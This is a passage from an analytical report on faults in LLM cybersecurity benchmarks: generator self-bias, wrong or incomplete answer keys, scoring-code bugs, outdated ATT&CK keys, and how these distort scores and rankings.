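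They also cite their small test in which four models extracted similar topics from the same texts. This is relevant evidence about the choice of topics, which is one part of choosing questions. But the models didn't write questions, so the test can't show whether they would have asked the same five things about each topic.

GPT-4-Turbo's fourth place might seem to show that it gained little from its own questions:

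| Model | Score on CSEBenchmark |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (generator) | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0% |

But a four-point self-bias would also fit this table. Without it, GPT-4-Turbo would have scored 79.9% and come sixth. It might equally have no self-bias, since nobody knows where it would have ranked on questions it didn't write.

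Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4o is a different model with different training, so its result is not circular. But models from the same developer tend to share errors and may share preferences too. GPT-4o leads DeepSeek-V3 by only half a point, so even a slight advantage from the shared developer could have put it first.

The conference's reviewers raised the same concern and suggested using several generators along with manual verification. Wang and colleagues replied that they would explore models such as DeepSeek and Claude as generators in future work.

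### An experiment that would measure it

The missing evidence would come from an experiment with several generators and a control set written by experts:

1. The team selects threat reports published after the tested models' training ended, so that none of the models can have seen them.
2. Three generators from different developers draft questions from these reports, with the same prompt and the same number of questions per report.
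3. Experts write the same number of questions from the same reports, without help from a model.
4. The team mixes all the questions and hides their origin. The same reviewers then answer them blind and correct the faulty ones, and the team keeps both the original and the edited versions.
5. The three generators take the whole exam, along with several models from other developers.

The calculation at the start of this section uses the expert-written questions as its reference set. The other generators' questions allow a second comparison. If GPT gains on its own questions but not on Claude's or Llama's, it has an advantage specific to the questions it wrote. If it gains on all three sets, it may just be good at model-written questions in general. Scores from other developers' models show how difficult each set is for a model that drafted none of it.

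The size of the experiment depends on the smallest self-bias worth detecting. For each question, take the generator's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and subtract the average result of the other models. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 from question to question. For an 80% chance of detecting a self-bias of 6 points at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\times 0.4}{0.06}\right)^2 \approx 700 \text{ questions}.$$

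Detecting a 3-point difference would take four times as many questions. With the 65 questions per generator in *Beyond Benchmarks*, the margin of error would be about 14 points. The formula assumes that questions are independent, so the team should use many reports with a few questions on each.

Reviewing four sets of 700 questions, or 2,800 in total, would take about 163 hours at CSEBenchmark's pace of 3.5 minutes per question. If the experts need 20 minutes to write each control question, that adds 233 hours. The total is about half of the 772 hours spent reviewing and correcting CSEBenchmark, although questions about long reports would probably take longer to check.

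Comparing the original and edited versions would show how much expert editing helps. Where a reviewer changed only the key, this needs no new model runs, because the team can score the same answers against both the old and new keys. Wang and colleagues could do this now for the 384 wrong keys that their reviewers replaced, if they kept the original drafts and GPT-4-Turbo's answers.

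## How faulty questions change scores and rankings

When a question's answer key is wrong, a model loses a point for giving the right answer and gains one for choosing the keyed answer. Any other wrong answer scores zero, as it would with a correct key. The effect on a score depends on how many keys are wrong and how often the model's answers match them.

### When mistakes fall evenly

Suppose a test has four options per question, one of them right, and a share $e$ of the keys is wrong. A model's true accuracy, $a$, is its score on the questions with correct keys. Assume that it finds the right answer equally often on the other questions, and that its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. It then matches a wrong key with probability $(1-a)/3$, and its observed score is

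$$(1-e)\,a+\frac{e\,(1-a)}{3}.$$

If 5% of questions have a wrong answer key, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.3%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 85.7%. Both lose more than four points, but the gap between them shrinks only from 5 points to 4.7. Apart from chance variation, their ranking also stays the same, because the observed score always rises with true accuracy.

Weaker models lose fewer points to wrong keys. A model with a true accuracy of 50% loses 1.7 points, and a blind guesser loses nothing, because a guess is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. A perfect model loses every question with a wrong key and scores exactly $1-e$, or 95%. This is the score cap, the highest score a model can reach by always answering correctly.

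Faulty questions distort comparisons of error rates more than comparisons of scores. A model that improves from 90% to 95% true accuracy makes half as many mistakes, but its observed failure rate falls by only about a third, from 14.3% to 9.7%.

### When a model repeats the wrong keys

In practice, mistakes don't fall evenly, because a model related to the generator may share its misconceptions. With $r$ as the share of wrong keys that a model repeats, the observed score becomes

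$$(1-e)\,a+e\,r.$$

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and a model related to the generator has a true accuracy of 90% and matches 60% of the wrong keys. Its observed score is $0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.60$, or 88.5%. An unrelated model whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options needs a true accuracy of 93% to get the same score, so the two models appear equal despite a three-point difference in true accuracy.

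Correcting the keys would open a gap between the two models. The unrelated model's score would rise to 93%, while the related model would score at most 87.5% because it answered at least 60% of the corrected questions wrongly. The 60% is an assumption, but wrong keys were also the largest cause of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured.

There is a limit to how large a lead wrong keys can reverse. If the better model leads by $d$ in true accuracy, the other model overtakes it only if it repeats enough additional wrong keys:

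$$e\,(r_2-r_1)>(1-e)\,d.$$

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the trailing model can overturn a one-point lead only if its rate of repeating those wrong keys exceeds the leader's by more than 19 percentage points. If the trailing model repeated every wrong key and the leader repeated none, the largest lead that could disappear would be $e/(1-e)$, where $e$ is the share of wrong keys. That is 5.3 points when 5% of keys are wrong and about 2 points when 2% are.

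### Why faults matter more near the cap

Strong models on an easy test are often only a point or two apart, which is well within the range that wrong keys can reverse. Their failures also contain a larger share of faulty questions. As a model improves, it misses fewer of the sound questions, but it still fails nearly all the questions with wrong keys. For a test with 5% wrong keys and evenly spread mistakes, the first formula gives:

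| True accuracy | Observed score | Share of failures with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.3% | 8% |
| 80% | 76.3% | 20% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

A developer who reads through a model's failures will learn mostly about the model if its accuracy is 50%, but will mostly find errors in the benchmark if its accuracy is 99%.

A score well above the cap is suspicious if the estimated fault rate is reliable. A model can score that high only by matching wrong keys, either because it makes the same errors as the generator or because the questions and keys were in its training data.

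### When the whole set of options must match

SecEval and CyberSOCEval use all-or-nothing scoring for their many questions with several correct options. Suppose A, B and D are correct but the key lists only A and D. A model that selects all three scores zero, although it agrees with the key on every option except B, while a model that overlooks B gets full credit.

Incomplete keys can even favour weaker models. Say a model recognises each of three correct options with probability $p$, independently, and never selects a wrong one. It matches a complete key with probability $p^3$ and a key that omits one option with probability $p^2(1-p)$:

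| Chance of recognising each option | Matches the complete key | Matches the incomplete key |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 51% | 12.8% |

The weaker model gets credit on incomplete keys almost three times as often as the stronger one. Weaker models also match wrong keys more often on single-answer questions with evenly spread mistakes, but there they have to pick one particular wrong option. To match an incomplete key, they only have to miss the same correct answer that the generator model missed, and the generator model's omission shows that this answer is easy to miss.

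Deason and colleagues also report a partial-credit score, the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of options that appear in both the answer and the key divided by the number that appear in either. The complete answer A, B and D would get 2/3 against the key A and D, so it would lose a third of a mark instead of a whole one. The incomplete answer, A and D, would still get full credit, so partial credit reduces the scoring error but doesn't remove it.

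This kind of fault could affect much of both CyberSOCEval and SecEval. The answer keys list several correct options for about 61% of CyberSOCEval's malware questions, 66% of its threat-report questions and 42% of SecEval's questions. A key that lists only one correct option can also be missing a second.

### Rankings before and after correction

The best measurement of these effects comes from outside security, in benchmarks that test whether AI systems can turn an English question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined two of these benchmarks. An AI reviewer tested each answer by running queries on the database, and experts checked every fault it reported. The experts then looked for similar mistakes in other questions and added mistakes that an earlier audit had found.

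Jin and colleagues found faults in 52.8% of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public answers. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its answer uses a column that includes kindergarten. Jin and colleagues also count ambiguous questions as faulty, which helps explain why their rate for BIRD is higher than the 34% that Zhou and colleagues found.

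To measure the effect on scores, they drew 100 random questions from BIRD's larger development set, which has 1,534, and corrected 48 of them. They then ran 16 openly available systems on the old and new versions. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. On average, a system moved five places. Some moved much further:

| System | Place before | Place after | Relative change in score |
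|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7th | Joint 1st | +31% |
| GenaSQL | 6th | Joint 1st | +27% |
| MAC-SQL | 14th | 5th | +29% |
| Contextual-SQL | 1st | 7th | Lower |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2nd | 11th | Lower |
| GSR | 4th | 13th | +3% |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after Jin and colleagues corrected the benchmark. For twelve of the questions it gained, they had changed only the answer, and CHESS's original query already matched the corrected answer on eleven of them. On five of the twelve, the human annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake on two of those five, so it originally got credit for both and CHESS did not. SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections.

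A system can also earn credit on a faulty question. CHESS's old score was 62%, above the 52% it could have reached without credit on any of the 48 faulty questions. A system can repeat the annotators' mistake or guess which reading of an ambiguous question they intended. Sometimes a wrong query also returns the same result as the right one, and for six questions Jin and colleagues had to change the database to tell the two apart.

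The rankings before and after correction had a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only 16 systems, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The sample of 100 questions seems representative, since its uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. But the sample is too small to show which system is best, so the corrected ranking is uncertain too.

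Running the systems again may also have changed some results. The published counts imply that CHESS lost credit for three questions not on the lists of corrected questions. This could be due to chance or to a correction to one database's description, which also affects other questions.

When people corrected the answer queries but left the questions and background information unchanged, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.59 with the fully corrected one. Some questions were still ambiguous or contained false information, which a corrected query can't fix. Similarly, correcting the answer wouldn't fix a security question that doesn't say whose recommendation it is asking about.

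These figures concern database queries written by people, and the fault rates are several times higher than the 15% that reviewers found in CSEBenchmark's uncorrected drafts. A security benchmark with 3% wrong answer keys would probably not reorder models this drastically, but it could still swap models that are two or three points apart.

### No comparable test in security

No one appears to have re-scored a published security benchmark after correcting its answer keys. Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts and scoring of eight benchmarks but left all the answer keys unchanged, including those their checker had rejected. CyberSOCEval's updated results from October 2025 followed a fix to its code. Both cases show that scores can change for reasons other than corrected keys.

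Berriche and colleagues have released the models' raw answers, so they could replace the rejected keys and re-score the models without running them again. SecEval would be a good place to start, as it has 216 flagged questions. If a quarter of those flags are right, which is roughly the average across the eight benchmarks, about 54 of SecEval's keys are wrong, or 2.5% of the total. In the standardised results, five models score between 71.8% and 74.2% on SecEval, so corrections on this scale could change their order.

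Correcting only the flagged keys will mostly raise scores. When models give the same wrong answer as the key, the question is not flagged, and correcting its key would lower scores. For a fair estimate, experts would also have to check a random sample of unflagged questions and correct any errors.

### Where the cap matters in 2026

The latest published scores put the three benchmarks in very different positions:

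| Benchmark | Best 2026 score found | Model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 96.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SecEval | 84.8% | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning |
| CyberSOCEval, malware | 29.7% | alias3-max |
| CyberSOCEval, threat reports | None | – |

The cap that faulty questions place on scores now matters for CyberMetric. With the benchmark's original settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 16 of the 500 questions. In the standardised results, it missed 19, GPT-5.4 missed 20, Qwen3.6 missed 22 and Gemma-4 missed 24. The gap between first and fourth place is five questions, which is less than the sampling error. If 1% of the answer keys were wrong, the five affected questions could account for about a quarter of Sonnet's 19 misses. Sonnet's score of 96.8% with the original settings is only 3.4 points higher than GPT-4o's score two years earlier, in 2024.

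The exact cap on scores is unknown. It may be very close to 100%, because a panel of specialists verified the 500 answers and the audit flagged none of them. But the audit could have missed a wrong key if only the four strongest models gave the correct answer. Experts could resolve much of this uncertainty by reviewing every question on which any of those four models was marked wrong. There are at most 85 such questions, so this would take about five hours at CSEBenchmark's pace of 3.5 minutes per question. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the full set of 10,000 questions are faulty. If all of those faults were wrong keys, the cap for the full set would be 97–98%.

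On SecEval, the best models still score some way below any likely cap, but faulty keys could already affect comparisons. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports the highest score, 84.8% for a small security model. GPT-5.4 led the audit's standardised results with 82.0%. These two scores come from different test setups, so they don't show that the small model is better. GPT-5.4 missed about 394 questions, and if it failed all of the estimated 54 with wrong keys, they would make up 14% of its failures. That share will grow as models improve. SecEval also has incomplete keys, but the audit's flags give only a rough idea of how many.

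On the few scores available, CyberSOCEval is furthest from its cap. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested several security models on 478 of the 609 malware questions. The smallest, with about 4 billion parameters, selected the exact set of correct options 20.7% of the time, and the largest, with 800 billion, 29.7%. The 2025 results, 23–34% on malware and 43–53% on threat reports, come from models that developers have since replaced. The new malware scores don't include the strongest general-purpose models of 2026, so they don't show how well the best current models would do.

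Faulty answer keys can distort scores even when models score far below the cap those keys impose. Deason and colleagues give no fault rate, and keys with several correct options leave more room for dispute. If 30% of the malware keys were wrong or incomplete and models never matched them, the cap would be 70%. A score of 29.7% would then mean that the model had answered 42% of the sound questions correctly. Correcting the keys would barely change the ranking if all models lost points at the same rate, but it would change how far they seem to be from doing an analyst's work.

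## Publishing, correcting and updating the benchmark

Carefully reviewed questions can still produce wrong scores, because a score also depends on the program that sends the questions and reads the replies. The first version of Deason and colleagues' paper, dated 15 September 2025, reported that models answered about 15–28% of CyberSOCEval's malware questions correctly. The revised version of November 2025 gives 23–34%. The lowest score rose by eight points and the highest by six, roughly twice the sampling margin for 609 questions. The best score in the first version falls in the middle of the corrected range.

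The scores changed after the authors fixed the bug that Microsoft's security staff reported, but the revised paper doesn't say what the bug was. The range for the threat-report questions stayed at 43–53%, so the bug was probably in code that only the malware test uses. It could have affected how the program prepared the logs, worded the prompt or read the replies. Comparing the models' raw replies from before and after the fix would show whether the models answered differently or the program graded the same answers differently.

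The paper's main conclusion still holds, since a benchmark with a top score of 34% is far from solved. But scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. A new model that scored 30% with the corrected code would appear to beat every model in the September paper, although some of those models may score higher than 30% with the same code.

Old figures also stay in circulation. For example, Cyber Security News carried the 15–28% range in its launch coverage. Even users who run the benchmark themselves may miss a correction to the questions, which are in a separate CrowdStrike repository. Meta instructs users to download them once and then run `git submodule update --init --recursive` to get later changes. But by default that command restores the version already recorded in the user's copy. Getting newer questions requires the `--remote` option, so someone who follows the instructions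 could run new code on old questions.

### Faults between the question and the score

The released program for CyberMetric's 500 verified questions adds an instruction that confuses some models. It ends with "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X stands for the chosen letter. Berriche and colleagues found that four of their ten models mostly failed to give a valid answer:

| Model | Typical reply | How often, out of 500 | Score |
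|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec | Nothing | 490 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4 | The placeholder, repeated | 404 | 4.0% |
| Primus-Merged | More instructions | 343 | 17.2% |
| Primus-Nemotron | Nothing | 401 | 19.2% |

The other six models had a median score of 91.9%. The scoring program searches for "ANSWER:" followed by a letter from A to D, and marks the question wrong if this is missing. When Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder, all four models gave valid answers, and Gemma-4 scored 95.2% in the standardised results.

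SecEval instructs models to "select the correct answers and respond with the letters ABCD only". On the 927 questions with several correct answers, the eight models with readable replies gave only one letter 10–33% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for these replies. Berriche and colleagues attribute the single-letter replies to a conflict between the plural "answers" in the instructions and question wording that suggests a single answer.

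Their printed example doesn't fit this explanation very well. The question asks for "the controls" that a mobile app needs, in the plural. The correct answer is A and D, but Gemma-4's reply was "D: Ensuring backend services". SecEval's program cuts off every reply after five tokens, and this one seems to end partway through the text of option D. The full reply may have included A as well, or it may have given only D. The 10–33% therefore includes some ordinary mistakes and probably some truncated replies. Running the same questions with a clearer instruction and a higher token limit would separate the causes.

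The five-token limit made all 2,189 requests to GPT-5.4 fail, because the service that hosts the model rejects limits below 16 tokens. SecEval's program saved the error messages as answers and scored them at 0.3% because of stray letters in the text. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Scoring faults can also raise a score. In CTIBench's task of matching vulnerabilities to CWE entries, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The scoring program leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so it reported 100%.

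### Undocumented settings and changed rankings

Berriche and colleagues compared the documentation and the released code for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks, including the prompt, the token limit and the treatment of unreadable answers. Of the 72 settings, 36 were undocumented, and the documentation and code conflicted on another eight. Someone working from the documentation alone would therefore have to guess 44 of them, or 61%. (The number may be 43. Berriche and colleagues say that AthenaBench's paper omits a constant used in scoring, but the version of February 2026 prints it.)

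None of the eight benchmarks documents its stop sequence, the text that makes the program end a reply. RedSage-Bench's program ends a reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break while it is still reasoning, so it scored 0% with the released setting and 85.9% without it.

Berriche and colleagues tested how much such settings affect rankings by running all ten models with standardised settings and the original questions and answer keys. Nine of the ten moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.4 was the exception, but this seems to depend on which SecEval run they counted. GPT-5.4 had the lowest SecEval score in the original run, which failed (0.3%), and the highest with standardised settings (82.0%), yet the ranking comparison shows no movement for it on that benchmark. If the failed run counts, GPT-5.4 moved nine places and all ten models moved at least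 three.

The original and standardised rankings had a correlation of 0.73 on CyberMetric, 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on the security part of MMLU. On the MMLU part, all four specialised security models fell by three to seven places. That part has only 100 questions, which leaves more room for chance, but when Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions of each benchmark 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

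The standardised ranking depends partly on choices that could defensibly be made differently, such as how to determine a model's answer. A program can read the answer letter from the model's reply or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each letter. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 did better by the first. Authors therefore need to publish these choices with the scores.

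### Why correct keys go out of date

An answer key that was correct at release can become wrong, because staff at the US National Vulnerability Database can revise a record after publication and other official assessors can add ratings that differ from theirs. For example, CVE-2021-42141 has two official ratings, but its CTIBench key contains only one.

AthenaBench's key for CVE-2025-3484 may show the effect of a revision to the database record. According to the key, an attacker needs local access and some action by the victim, which gives a severity of 7.8. But the record also lists a rating of 9.8 from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, for an attack over the network that needs no action by the victim. Berriche and colleagues' checker marked the key as wrong. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *AthenaBench*, used the database's own rating wherever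 it had one, so the key may have matched the record when they downloaded it, which a dated copy of the record would confirm or rule out.

ATT&CK changes too. On 28 April 2026, MITRE released version 19, which splits the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. Some technique identifiers also changed. According to *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, Elastic's guide for users of its security software, T1562 (Impair Defenses) and two of its subtypes are now part of a new technique, T1685 (Disable or Modify Tools), and the other subtypes have new numbers.

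This affects an example in Alam and colleagues' paper. An attacker stops the security software on a Windows server and changes its settings so that scanning doesn't resume after a restart. The question asks for the ATT&CK technique, and the answer key gives T1562. A model that has learned version 19 should answer T1685 and would lose the point, while a model with outdated knowledge would be marked correct. AttackSeqBench has a similar problem, because Defense Evasion is one of the most common tactics in its source reports.

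Old answer keys remain in use after such changes. *MiST*, from September 2026, reports results on AthenaBench's technique task five months after version 19 came out. Unless the benchmark's developers had updated the keys, some answers that were correct under version 19 were probably marked wrong.

Authors can keep an answer key correct by naming the version in the question ("In ATT&CK version 18, which technique..."), but the question gradually becomes a test of historical knowledge. If a benchmark is meant to measure current knowledge, someone has to update its keys.

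### How AthenaBench refreshes its data

Alam and colleagues designed AthenaBench as an updatable successor to CTIBench. Its scripts download records from the vulnerability database and ATT&CK for a chosen date range. The published version uses vulnerabilities from January to July 2025 and techniques that MITRE added or changed between January 2024 and July 2025. When several vulnerabilities have identical descriptions, the scripts keep only the latest. They also drop very short descriptions and, for the weakness-naming task, any vulnerability with more than one CWE entry.

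They revised the scoring too. CTIBench reports how far a model's severity ratings are from the key on average, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts this average error into a percentage:

$$1-\frac{\text{average error}}{7.7}.$$

Dividing the average error by 7.7, the distance between the lowest and highest severity in the data (2.3 and 10), makes the result easier to combine with other tasks, but it also makes the differences between models look smaller. GPT-4 scored 84.7% and GPT-5 scored 85.4%, which correspond to average errors of about 1.18 and 1.12 points. The released program also ignores ratings it can't read. When Berriche and colleagues counted these as maximum errors, nine of the ten models scored lower, with a median drop of 55.9 percentage points.

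GPT-5 drafted 3,879 knowledge questions, then GPT-5 and a Gemini model tried to answer them. People inspected only the questions where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key, so they didn't see questions where both models agreed with a wrong key. They removed 279 questions and corrected 126, which means at least 10% of the drafts needed a change.

Despite the newer data, AthenaBench received more flags than any other benchmark in the 2026 audit. Refreshing the data replaces old records, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between assessors or correct mistakes in new records. The published questions also date from mid-2025, and they become current only when someone reruns the scripts, checks the result and releases a new version.

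The date filter also protects only weakly against questions that models saw in training. It accepts any technique that MITRE changed during the period, and MITRE counts even a corrected typo or web address as a change (*Updates*, October 2026 edition). A "recent" technique may therefore have been online for years.

### What to publish with the questions

Many of these problems would be easier to find or fix if the authors published a release record:

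| Part of the record | What it contains | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The passage or log behind each question, with its version and date | Finding every question that depends on T1562 |
| Models | The exact versions of the generator and validator | Checking for self-bias |
| Prompts | The full text used for drafting, validation and testing | Spotting a misleading placeholder |
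| Reviewer decisions | Each reviewer's first answer, verdict and edits | Estimating how many faults reviewers missed |
| Fault counts | The number of each kind before and after review | Judging what the review achieved |
| Threshold | The limit, the sample size and the number of attempts | Checking a claim such as CyberSOCEval's, whose threshold is unpublished |
| Scoring code | A numbered version with all settings, including the rule for unreadable answers | Repeating the test exactly |
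| Change log | Each change, with its date, reason and effect on scores | Knowing which scores are comparable |
| Error reports | A public address and a named maintainer | Getting faults corrected |

An entry in the change log can be short. An invented one for the T1562 question might read:

> Version 1.2 (4 May 2026) changes the answer key for question 212 from T1562 to T1685 to match ATT&CK version 19. With the new key, two of the twelve models gain a point and seven lose one.

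To report how a correction affects scores, the maintainers need the models' original replies, which Berriche and colleagues recommend storing. If the prompt or token limit changes, the maintainers need to run the models again. For models hosted by a company, Berriche and colleagues also recommend recording the exact model name and the time of the test, since the company may change the model without changing its name.

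Most of the record takes little work to produce, because the authors already have the prompts, the code and the reviewers' edits. Maintenance takes more. A script can use MITRE's list of revoked entries to find outdated identifiers, but a person still has to check whether the replacement technique fits the question.

### Openness and leaked answers

Publishing every question with its source and answer key helps outsiders find errors, but the files can end up in training data. A model could then repeat the keys from memory, including the wrong ones. Models that can search the web don't need to memorise them. With web search, GPT-5's score on the AthenaBench task of choosing defences rose from 32.6% to 51.9%. In the printed example, it found the relevant ATT&CK page, as a good analyst would, but it could find a published answer key the same way.

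As a compromise, Alam and colleagues published 950 questions and offered researchers the full 8,100 on request. They drew ten random subsets and chose the one whose results best matched the full benchmark. For each of the twelve models, the combined scores on the two sets differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores match less closely on individual tasks. For example, GPT-5 identified the attacker in 39% of the 100 cases in the full set but only 30% of the 50 public ones.

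Withholding questions makes errors harder to find. Berriche and colleagues tested all 8,100 questions, but an outsider with only the public set would have seen about 12% of them. Private questions also may not stay private, because testing a hosted model means sending them to the company that runs it.

The prompts, scoring code, fault counts, threshold and change log reveal few or no answers, so there is little reason to withhold them. It is reasonable to keep some of the questions private, have an independent team check a random sample of the private ones, and publish the whole set once a new one replaces it. At CSEBenchmark's pace, reviewing 300 replacement questions would take about 18 hours.
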